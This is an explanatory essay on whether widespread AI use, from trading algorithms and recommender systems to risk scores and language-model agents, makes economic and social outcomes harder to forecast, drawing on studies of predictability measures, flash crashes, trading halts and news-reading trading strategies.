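# Is widespread AI deployment making the social and economic world harder to forecast?

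## What counts as harder to forecast

Social and economic forecasting means estimating future quantities, such as next year's inflation, a share price, an election result or a video's audience. Forecasters use artificial intelligence (AI) to make these estimates, and AI systems also take part in the events being forecast by trading shares, choosing what people see online, scoring defendants and patients for risk, and carrying out tasks for users. Wide deployment could make the world harder to forecast, for instance through flash crashes (large price falls that mostly reverse within minutes, with no news to explain them). It could also make forecasting easier, for instance where people react to a forecast in ways that bring it about. People disagree about which effect is larger partly because "harder to forecast" covers several things that can change in opposite directions.

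### Swings, errors and predictability

US inflation, for example, became "both harder and easier to forecast" after the early 1980s, according to Stock and Watson's *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007). Forecast errors shrank. A standard method that extrapolates from past inflation typically missed the coming year's rate by 1.89 percentage points from 1970 to 1983, but by only 0.62 points from 1984 to 2004. However, it became harder to improve on that method with a richer model. Adding the unemployment rate cut the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) by 12% in the earlier period but raised it by 48% in the later one.

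To keep such cases straight one needs separate words. Volatility is how much a quantity moves, whether or not anyone can foresee the moves. Forecast error is how far the forecasts miss. Predictability is how much better the best available forecast does than a simple baseline, for a stated quantity and a stated time ahead. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, take the usual formula from the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold:

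predictability = 1 − (mean squared forecast error ÷ variance of the outcome)

The variance is the mean squared distance of the outcome from its average, so it equals the mean squared error of a forecaster who always predicts the average. A score of 0 means the forecast does no better than that forecaster, and 1 means it is perfect. Statisticians call this score R², the share of variance that a model explains.

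Consider a series in which each value keeps 80% of the last one and adds a random shock:

y(t) = 0.8 · y(t−1) + shock

The best forecast is 0.8 times today's value, and its error equals the shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is 1. The variance of the series is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.78, so predictability is 1 − 1/2.78 = 0.64. If the shocks double in size, the typical error doubles to 2 and the mean squared error rises to 4, but the variance also quadruples, to 11.1, so predictability stays at 0.64. Predictability changes only if the carry-over from one period to the next changes.

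| Carry-over | Size of shocks | Volatility (standard deviation of y) | Typical error | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the series gets calmer and the errors halve, but a forecaster can add much less. Something like this happened in the United States. In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) fitted this kind of series to quarterly inflation and found that the carry-over fell from 0.84 in 1974–1991 to 0.32 in 1992–2001, which by the formula lowers predictability from 0.71 to 0.10. For output growth a year ahead, the squared error of a naive rule (growth will equal its average so far) fell by almost two thirds, while the central bank staff's forecasts went from 20% better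 than the naive rule to 29% worse. Smaller shocks on their own leave R² unchanged for this series, as the first two rows of the table show, although D'Agostino and Whelan remark in passing that they would raise it.

Stock-market volatility alone is weak evidence that the future has become less certain, though commentators often treat it as a sign of that. Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, removed the foreseeable part of hundreds of economic series and tracked the size of what remained. They found three big episodes of uncertainty between 1960 and 2011, all around deep recessions, whereas an earlier count based on stock-market volatility listed 17. The comparison is enough to show that volatility is weak evidence, even though their measure tracks the size of forecast errors and not the ratio in the formula.

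Predictability depends as much on the forecast horizon as on the choice of measure. In the worked series, it is 0.64 one step ahead, 0.41 at two steps, 0.17 at four and 0.03 at eight. Diebold and Kilian estimated that US private investment was close to 80% predictable one quarter ahead, 20% at one year and essentially unpredictable beyond two years. Their baseline is a forecast ten years ahead, which lets the measure work for series that drift and have no fixed average. Within investment, business inventories were virtually unpredictable after one year, while spending on structures was still more than 20% predictable after five. A claim that AI has made "the economy" less predictable therefore means little unless it specifies the quantity and the horizon. Trading programs might make prices harder to forecast over minutes without changing how hard it is to forecast growth over the next decade.

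### Forecasts in the form of probabilities

Many forecasts concern events that either happen or do not, such as a recession. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is a different property, which means that, for example, events a forecaster puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

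Suppose that five out of ten events happen. Anna gives each of the ten a probability of 50%. She is calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.25. Ben gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. He is also calibrated, and his score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Carla sorts the events as Ben does but gives them 100% and 0%. She is wrong twice and scores 0.20. Her overconfidence makes her score worse than Ben's, but it is still better than Anna's, because Anna's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

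The Brier score is a mean squared error, so the formula for predictability still applies. Outcomes that happen half the time have a variance of 0.25, which gives Anna a predictability of 0, Ben 0.36 and Carla 0.20. Events that happen one time in ten have a variance of only 0.09, so anyone who always says "10%" will score 0.09 without knowing anything about individual cases. If forecasters' Brier scores improve over the years, the questions may simply have become easier.

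Models of real data can also predict averages well and individual cases poorly. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) cites a model of how far posts spread on Twitter. Its predictions matched the actual spread almost perfectly on average (an R² of 0.98), but explained about a third of the variance for individual posts.

### How far prediction can go

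Some forecasting errors could not have been avoided with the information available. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) divides squared error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between a model's forecast and the true average for such people, and it is the only part a better algorithm can reduce. The paper draws on a contest in which hundreds of researchers used 12,942 survey items, gathered between birth and age nine, to predict the school grades and other life outcomes of American 15-year-olds. The best entry for grades reached a predictability of 0.19. Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families. One boy had a grade average of 1.75 against a forecast of 3.15 because, in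 the term that counted, he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games, which no survey at age nine could have recorded.

Societies and markets are also hard to forecast because they are complex systems, in which many parts interact and their joint behaviour goes far beyond the sum of their individual behaviours. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) traces the unpredictability of such systems to two sources. One is chaos, in which tiny errors grow with time, so forecasts work only over short periods. The other is interaction, which may amplify or damp a stimulus, so an analyst who knows the general pattern of responses may still be unable to predict the size of the next one.

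Martin and colleagues tried to find the limit on how accurately anyone can predict how widely a Twitter post will spread. Their best model, which used data on hundreds of millions of posts, explained 48% of the variance, and the author's past success alone predicted spread almost as well. They then simulated a network of seven million users in which they knew all the rules. Very good prediction was possible only when posts hardly differed in quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Small departures from either condition sharply reduced the best possible accuracy, and they concluded that the practical limit is not far from what their model had already reached.

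Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to conclusions of this kind. What looks like chance may be information that nobody has measured yet, so the error remaining at any date cannot be used to work out how much is truly random. This objection seems right, and it means that nobody can say with confidence whether AI has raised or lowered the ultimate limit on predictability. The accuracy that forecasts actually achieve can still be measured, but AI may affect both parts of the error. Better algorithms may reduce learning error while new kinds of events add irreducible error, so the total could rise or fall. One partial remedy is to run the same fixed method over old and new data, as Stock and Watson did. Any change in its accuracy then comes from the world, although a fixed method will also miss any new pattern that a newer one would have picked up.

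### Four kinds of system

"AI" covers software that affects events in quite different ways. Trading programs buy and sell by rules, some simple and fixed and others learned from data, and they respond to each other faster than a person can follow. Recommender systems choose and rank what each user of a platform sees, so they affect events by influencing what very many people pay attention to.

Institutions such as courts, hospitals and employment offices use predictive models to score people for risk or need. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these settings from online platforms because a small number of officials decide how to act on the scores and can overrule them. In one large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. When officials do act on the scores, even a simple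 system can change the data it later learns from, a feedback loop that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. They are systems trained on text that can read, write and take actions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that accept a general instruction, such as to make a million dollars on a retail platform, then form a plan and make transactions to carry it out. Language models sometimes behave like the rational agents in economics textbooks, but the way developers build them can also make them behave differently from what economic theory predicts.

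Researchers have studied trading programs for far longer than AI agents, but findings about markets may not apply to agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) compares high-frequency trading with a future electricity grid in which many AI agents respond to changing prices. The comparison is plausible, but the grid is a scenario rather than something observed, and the paper points out that a grid failure means blackouts, while a market crash mainly costs money. Findings may also fail to carry over between systems of the same kind. Liu and colleagues report that some early-warning systems for sepsis, a life-threatening condition, led to more treatment or fewer deaths, while a widely used commercial one missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outsiders tested it, despite raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

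### No second world without AI

Even a well-measured fall in predictability would not show what caused it. AI spread through the economy in the same years as a pandemic, several wars and a round of tariffs. In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found it so hard to settle on consistent assumptions during the Middle East conflict that it published a "reference forecast" instead of the usual baseline in its *World Economic Outlook*. By July, the war was hurting energy importers while AI-driven demand was helping the countries that supply the technology, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026). Large forecast errors for 2026 would not by themselves show how much was due to the war and how much to AI. Also in July, over 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for urgent work to understand what AI is doing to the economy, as Lichtenberg (2026)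 reported in *'We are driving in the fog'*. Their appeal is evidence that AI's effects are poorly understood, not that the economy has become less predictable.

Comparing outcomes before and after deployment does not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues note that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment, but such tools often arrive with wider reforms, and it is hard to tell which caused the change.

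A randomised experiment removes that doubt, because chance alone decides who gets the system. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. To learn whether the advising also changed how predictable students' results were, researchers would have to compare how well an observer could predict them in each group, and studies seldom report that comparison. Such a trial also measures what happens when only some people have the tool, which may be a poor guide to what happens when everybody does.

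Researchers who cannot randomise can sometimes use staggered introductions instead. If some exchanges or regions adopt a system earlier than others, and would otherwise have moved in step, the late adopters show what would have happened without it. This comparison misses effects that reach everyone. Suppose a trading program cuts forecast errors by 2% on each exchange that installs it, while its spread through the market raises errors by 3% on all exchanges. The comparison would show a 2% improvement, even though errors on the adopting exchanges rose by about 1% overall. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) proposes a statistical method for estimating the common effect along with the local one. For AI's effect on predictability, the common effect may be the larger of the two.

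In a simulation, a researcher can run the same artificial market or network with and without the AI system, as many times as necessary, and measure the difference in predictability. The result holds for the behaviour the researcher wrote into the model. Only data from outside the model can show whether real traders, readers or agents behave that way.

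## Trading algorithms and flash crashes

Financial markets offer unusually good data because exchanges record every trade and regulators can often see which account made it. High-frequency traders are the fastest users of trading programs, also called trading algorithms. They trade with their own money all day and rarely hold large positions. Most of the programs in the best-known crashes followed simple rules and did not learn from data, so these crashes are better evidence about fast automation than about machine learning.

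### How selling feeds on itself

On an electronic exchange, traders post offers to buy or sell a set amount at a set price. The list of waiting offers is the order book, and the amount waiting near the current price is its depth. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between their buying and selling prices, called the spread. They keep their holdings small, so they can absorb a large sale only briefly before they need someone else to buy.

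A large sale uses up the best offers to buy, and the price drops to the next ones. The drop triggers more selling. Stop-loss orders, for instance, become orders to sell when the price reaches a chosen level, and investors who trade with borrowed money may have to sell when their lenders ask for more collateral. Market makers risk buying just before another fall, so they lower their prices, offer to buy less or leave the market. The next sale then moves the price further, and if the offers near the current price run out, a trade may take place far below the last one.

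Suppose each fall of 1% triggers sales that push the price down by a further k%, where k is less than 1. The whole fall is then

total fall = first fall × (1 + k + k² + …) = first fall ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.4, an initial fall of 1% grows to 1.67%. If market makers then withdraw half the depth, each sale moves the price about twice as far, so k rises to 0.8 and the same initial fall grows to 5%. When k reaches 1, the fall stops only if new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading. In real crashes k changes from second to second, but the formula shows why the same shock can be harmless on one day and severe on another.

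The crash of October 1987, when US shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, is the usual precedent. Many large investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a formula that limits losses by selling as prices fall. One simple version holds shares worth three times the gap between the fund's value and a floor. A fund of $100 million with a floor of $80 million holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, it loses $6 million, the gap shrinks to $14 million and the formula allows only $42 million in shares. The fund still has $54 million, so it must sell $12 million. Such formulas governed $60–90 billion of shares in 1987, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. Investors without a formula also sold, so there is no way to tell from this episode how large the crash would have been without portfolio insurance.

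### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. On an already volatile day, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 contracts as a hedge for shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Because volume tends to jump in a panic, such a program sells faster as conditions get worse.

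| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. The full order is worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and longer-term investors buy at first. Arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the matching shares, which carries the pressure into the stock market. |
| 2:45:28 | Buyers are offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the depth early that day. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
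| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, prices steady and the E-mini soon starts to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop. |

Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders using records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before. They called an account a high-frequency trader if it kept its holdings close to zero and was among the 16 most active accounts that did so. These 16 accounts made about 34% of trades by volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

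The high-frequency traders took positions far too small to stop the fall. Their combined holdings never rose above about 4,000 contracts, while longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought during the decline. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further during this selling.

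Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash. For each second, they compared the change in these traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. While prices were falling, the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from the one on the earlier days, although it did change for ordinary market makers. This is good evidence against the idea that high-frequency traders panicked or started the crash, but their usual behaviour may still do harm. On the earlier days, they made 34% of all purchases that took up a waiting offer to sell, but 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts traded before the price rose. The pattern fits a strategy of buying from slower traders who have not yet updated their prices. This strategy makes it costlier for slower firms to keep offers in the order book.

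The data cover completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they can't show how quickly each group withdrew its offers. They also can't show what would have happened with slower traders in the same role. There is even some dispute about the part the mutual fund's program played. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would execute at once, but a later academic study of the program's trades found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

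### Sterling in 2016 and the VIX in 2024

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and regained most of the loss within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) reconstructs the event using data from a platform that handles 5–10% of trading in that currency pair. A minute before the fall, the platform's order book held about £60 million of orders near the current price. Sell orders began to outnumber buy orders at 00:07:00, and by 00:07:17 hardly any buy orders were left. Orders near the current price returned, disappeared again just after 00:09 and started to build up again about half a minute later.

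Noss and colleagues used earlier data on how far orders usually move the exchange rate to estimate that the sales they observed should have lowered the pound by between 1.03% and 2.87%. That range covers the first 1.8% of the fall but leaves most of the crash unexplained. The rest most likely happened because buyers withdrew.

In *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, examined about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives and found that banks and other dealers largely withdrew from the market during the crash. Their trading fell from a normal rate of about £32 million a second to £0.2 million, and spreads grew to 60 times their usual size. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders stepped in, and the share of trading by firms other than dealers rose from 35% to 98%, although the market was much smaller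 by then. Nobody has established what started the fall. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), an inquiry for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, emphasises the time of day and automatic hedging by firms that had sold options. The FCA adds that a badly tuned algorithm and human error remain possible triggers.

Before the US market opened on 5 August 2024, the VIX jumped by 180% to almost 66, a level it had previously reached only in the crises of 2008 and March 2020. The index measures how much movement in US shares option prices imply for the coming month. It closed that day at about 39. Japanese shares had just fallen by 12%, and *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, 2024) attributes that fall mainly to borrowing. Investors had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets, and when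 volatility rose, they had to provide more security or sell. Japan's clearing house raised the deposits it required on some share-index positions by 60–80%.

Much of the jump in the VIX came from the way Cboe, its owner, calculates it. The formula uses the midpoint between the prices at which market makers offer to buy and sell options. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024) gives the example of an option with a buying price of 5 cents and a selling price of 15. If nervous market makers move these to 10 and 30 cents, the midpoint doubles from 10 to 20, even if no one trades. Options that pay out only if shares fall accounted for about 86% of the spike, and trading in them before the market opened was not much heavier than usual. Cboe accepted that thin trading played a role but said that fear of contagion from the falls abroad justified the rise, according to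 Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024).

Neither of the two BIS studies of August 2024 attributes the episode to trading algorithms, so the spike is not evidence that algorithms are making markets less stable. The same feedback loop ran through loans and deposits, which shows that falling prices can cause further falls even when fast traders don't play a central role.

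### What algorithms do on ordinary days

Crashes alone are a poor basis for judging trading algorithms because they exclude ordinary days. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange introduced software that automatically updated its quoted prices, a job clerks had done by hand. The faster quotes made algorithmic trading more practical. The exchange introduced the software to different groups of shares on different dates, so researchers could compare shares that had it with those still waiting. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads on large companies' shares and made quoted prices reflect more information. They found no clear effect for small companies.

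Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2021), in *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality*, studied 42 stock markets between 2001 and 2011. For variation in algorithmic trading, they used the dates when exchanges first let traders place computers next to the exchange's own. On average, more algorithmic trading led to lower trading costs and more efficient prices, but also higher volatility. The evidence that algorithms improve markets on ordinary days is therefore much stronger for trading costs than for volatility. Both studies are staggered comparisons, so the missing intercept applies to them too.

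For small crashes, the most detailed evidence comes from the UK. In *How do participants behave during Flash events?*, Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018) searched the order books of the 350 largest London-listed companies from January 2014 to June 2015. They looked for price moves of at least 1% that were more than three times the recent norm, came with heavy trading and reversed by at least half within 30 minutes. They excluded events that were linked to news, were confined to one trading venue or triggered a halt in London. This left 40 events, of which 22 were crashes and 18 were sudden rises. The quickest event took less than a second.

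Large investment banks, which trade mainly for clients, contributed most to the price moves. They and similar firms made 74% of the trades, compared with 21% for high-frequency traders. The high-frequency traders at first traded against the move and later joined it, though on a much smaller scale. Both groups kept posting offers, but more slowly than other traders took them. In events that lasted less than a second, high-frequency traders cancelled their best offers and returned only when the pressure had eased. In longer events, they posted new offers further from the current price, which worsened the gaps in the order book. On average, high-frequency traders made £2,200 per event, while the banks lost £633.

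Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues describe who did what but do not estimate how many of the 40 events would have happened without fast traders. They also could not tell whether the banks' trades came from the banks' own programs or from clients' orders. A larger American study, *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018), similarly found that high-frequency traders on balance absorbed the pressure when one share moved sharply. But they added to it when several shares moved sharply at once, as happens in a market-wide crash.

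### Whether crashes have become more common

Share price volatility in the United States has not climbed as trading algorithms have spread. It peaked in 2008 and 2020, during a banking crisis and a pandemic, and 2017 was one of the calmest years on record, although algorithms already did a large part of the trading. This rules out a large, steady increase in volatility caused by algorithms, but the crises could easily mask a smaller effect.

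Evidence on the number of flash crashes is weaker. The BIS inquiry concluded in 2017 that they were occurring in a broader range of markets than before, and known cases include US shares in 2010, US government bonds in 2014 and sterling in 2016. But a list of known cases doesn't show whether crashes have become more frequent, because analysts now have finer data and look harder for them, and before electronic trading nobody could have recorded a crash that lasted less than a second.

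Counts of small crashes also depend on the definition. The UK study compared each move with the share's movements over the previous 20 trading days, so a move of a given size is more likely to count in a calm month than in a volatile one. Counts of trading halts are even harder to compare over time, because US regulators introduced new halts for single shares after May 2010, and any increase since then may only reflect the added rules. A fair test would apply one fixed definition to several decades of order-book records, but the records themselves have changed over that time. Without such a test, it is unclear whether miniature crashes have become more frequent.

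### Trading halts and price bands

Exchanges try to break the loop by pausing trading, as happened for five seconds in May 2010. That type of pause starts when a run of stop-loss orders would move the E-mini more than six index points beyond its last price. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but can't trade, which gives slower buyers time to notice a bargain. An auction then sets a new price. US rules also halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 has fallen 7% from the previous day's close. For single shares, they forbid trades outside a price range based on the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this range, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

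The E-mini's price began to recover immediately after the pause in trading, which is the best-known evidence that halts work. This is a single case, and the price might have recovered anyway once it had fallen far enough to attract buyers. Still, the timing is striking because buy orders had almost run out when the pause began.

Pausing trading in one market can shift disruption to another. On the same afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares while other venues kept trading. Its pause for Procter & Gamble began at 2:45:52, but the share reached its low at 2:47:15 because brokers sent their orders to venues with fewer buyers, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades. Accenture's pause began at 2:46:10, and less than two minutes later its shares traded at one cent. A similar problem may have occurred in 2016, when an automatic pause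 in sterling futures removed a price that many market makers rely on when trading the currency itself. Noss and colleagues list this as one possible reason buyers vanished, but they could not say how much it mattered.

A halt that traders expect may also speed up a fall in prices, since anyone who wants to sell will try to do so before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and withdrew it after it closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Shares were also falling for other reasons, so this does not prove that the rule made things worse.

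These cases favour halts that cover every venue trading the same thing and last long enough for buyers to arrive, without shutting sellers out for the day. They are less informative about new kinds of trader. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulates a market with language-model traders, and the pause for single US shares did not start in any of 300 runs with a false headline.

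### Calm averages and rare extremes

Average volatility can stay the same while crashes get worse. For example, one market might have daily price changes with a standard deviation of 1% over a year of 250 trading days. A second might have a standard deviation of 0.9% on 249 days and a 7% fall on the remaining day. The second market's variance is (249 × 0.9² + 7²) ÷ 250, or about 1.0, so its daily volatility over the year is also about 1%. An analyst who looked only at that figure would miss that the second market was calmer on most days and far worse on one.

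Flash crashes are even easier to miss, because prices recover before the day ends. Volatility calculated from closing prices leaves out nearly all of the pound's 9% fall. The quick recovery also means that a flash crash ruins forecasts for the next few minutes but barely affects those for the next month. Noss and colleagues noted that no flash event up to 2018 had lasting consequences for how markets function.

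Calm markets may also contribute to extreme price moves. According to Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues, a long spell of low volatility before August 2024 encouraged investors to borrow more, and those loans then forced them to sell at the same time. If algorithms do make trading cheaper and prices steadier on ordinary days, investors could respond by making larger bets, which would offset some of the gain.

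In Kohli's simulation, AI agents manage clients' savings and automatically cut their holdings when volatility or losses rise. The worst 1% of five-day market moves caused by the agents grew roughly with the square root of the agents' market share, so quadrupling the share about doubled the size of those moves, while overall volatility hardly changed. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Because the model assumes the automatic selling rules, it shows that extreme moves can grow while overall volatility stays steady, but not that this is happening now.

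It may take a long time to tell from real data whether algorithms have made severe crashes more frequent. Suppose such crashes used to happen an average of twice a decade, independently of one another, and algorithms have doubled that rate. There would still be about a 24% chance of two or fewer in the next ten years.

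## Why better prediction makes price moves harder to predict

Trading programs that forecast well can make prices harder to forecast, as can the shock of a flash crash. If a program calculates from the morning's news that a share is worth 5% more, its owner buys until the price has risen by about that much, and nobody can then use the same news to predict tomorrow's price change. The trading removes return predictability, the extent to which anyone can forecast future price changes from public information.

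### Why only surprises are left

The classic version of this argument comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015), deduced that the next price change should be uncorrelated with earlier ones. In a simple form, suppose that today's price is traders' best estimate of what an asset is worth, given what they know today. Tomorrow's price will be their best estimate given what they know tomorrow. If they expected to raise the estimate tomorrow, they would raise it now. Writing E for an average over everything that might happen,

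E(price tomorrow, given today's knowledge) = E(value, given today's knowledge) = price today

so the expected change is zero. Samuelson also allowed for a constant average gain, such as investors might demand for taking risks. The argument covers the direction of price moves but not their size. Traders may know that a share will jump when the company reports its earnings without knowing which way, so volatility can be predictable where returns are not.

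Suppose that a company releases news, equally often good or bad, that changes the value of its shares by 5%.

| | Move on day 1 | Move on days 2 and 3 | Forecastable after day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow readers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Fast readers | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose also that unrelated events move the share over days 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 2%. With slow readers, the variance of the return over those two days is 2² + 2² = 8. A forecaster who has read the news has an error variance of 4, so predictability is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. With fast readers, the variance and the error variance are both 4, so predictability is 0. The forecaster's errors are no larger than before, but the news no longer helps predict the return over those two days. The first-day jump has grown from 3% to 5%, which an observer could easily mistake for instability.

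### Why some predictability survives

Samuelson's argument can't hold completely. If prices already contained all information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would then contain no information. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that prices must reveal information only partly, so that traders who pay for research can earn a return on it. Random changes in supply keep prices from revealing everything, since other traders can't tell whether a price rose because of good news or because supply fell.

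In their model, traders can pay a cost c to learn part of what an asset will pay out. More of them pay until the informed and the uninformed do equally well. As long as some traders pay and others don't, this happens when

variance left for those who see only the price ÷ variance left for those who paid = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, people who only watch the price face about 10.5% more variance than people who did the research. If the cost halves, the gap shrinks to about 5.1%. Language models plausibly lower the cost of reading company news, so the model implies that prices will reveal more and leave less to forecast. More random trading would not change this, because it hides informed trades better and so attracts more traders into research. The model does assume that traders compete, and collusion among trading algorithms could keep information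 out of prices.

### A trading strategy based on ChatGPT

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) is the best-known test of how well language models interpret financial news. In the October 2025 version, Lopez-Lira and Tang gave GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT, headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They asked it whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain news for the company's shares in the short term. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have included the price moves that followed the headlines.

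Most of the headlines came out while the market was closed. Shares with headlines that GPT-4 classified as good news opened 1.27% higher on average, and those with bad news opened 1.79% lower. A portfolio based on these classifications would have gained on 93% of days, but only for someone who could trade before the news came out. Lopez-Lira and Tang therefore tested a strategy that starts at the opening price. It buys the shares with good news and sells short those with bad news, which means selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall. It earned an average of 0.34% on the first day before costs. Prices moved another 0.19% in the same direction on the second day, but did not reliably continue after that. Trading costs of 0.2% for each purchase and sale would have eliminated the profit.

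The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news. It also depended on the type of news. Prices reflected earnings reports and clinical trial results immediately, but reacted slowly to news of insiders trading their company's shares.

Lopez-Lira and Tang tracked the strategy's performance over time using its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of returns. They scaled it to a year, so a ratio of 1 means the average yearly gain over the safe asset is as large as the typical yearly swing in returns. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations that treat daily returns as independent draws from a bell curve.

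| Period | Sharpe ratio | Days with a gain | Standard error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 66% | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 59% | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 56% | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 53% | 1.5 |

We would expect this decline if investors were using language models to read the news. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed. The timing weakens the AI explanation. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. An earlier model, GPT-3.5, was available from March 2022, and hedge funds were starting to use such tools that year, but this early use is unlikely to have already changed the whole market.

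Chance could also explain much of the decline. The first figure comes from three months of trading, and the fall from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in 2024 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Share prices fell in 2022 and rose in 2023, which may have affected a strategy that made most of its money on bad news. Traders may also have copied the strategy from the paper itself, which first came out in April 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang give a reason to doubt another explanation, that GPT-4's training data covered early events in the sample. Compared with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 did better in the later months, when such data should have helped least.

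A stricter test found no drift left to trade on in 2026. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) fixed their methods in advance, then tested several models on news about S&P 500 companies from January to July. Three commercial models' readings of the news had correlations of 0.074 to 0.077 with price moves between the previous close and the opening, but about zero with moves during the rest of the day. For a model they had trained themselves, the correlation with the whole day's move fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in the test. None of the strategies they had specified showed a reliable profit after accounting for trading costs and the number of variants tried.

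The commercial models came out after the test period and often identified companies whose names Dehkordi and colleagues had hidden, so their predictions may have drawn on training data about some of the events. That should have made prediction easier, which makes the failure after the opening more convincing. But the failure doesn't show that AI removed the drift, because the test covered only large companies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found no drift after bad news for the largest third of companies in their sample.

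### Patterns that faded before ChatGPT

Share prices were losing predictable patterns long before language models could read headlines. For example, shares in highly profitable companies, and shares that have recently risen, have tended to earn higher returns afterwards. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 such predictors. Strategies based on them earned 26% less after the original study's data ended, and 58% less after publication. Statistical luck in the original studies could explain at most the first drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned about the patterns and traded on them. In support, they found more trading in the relevant shares after publication, and lower remaining returns where trading was cheap and less risky.

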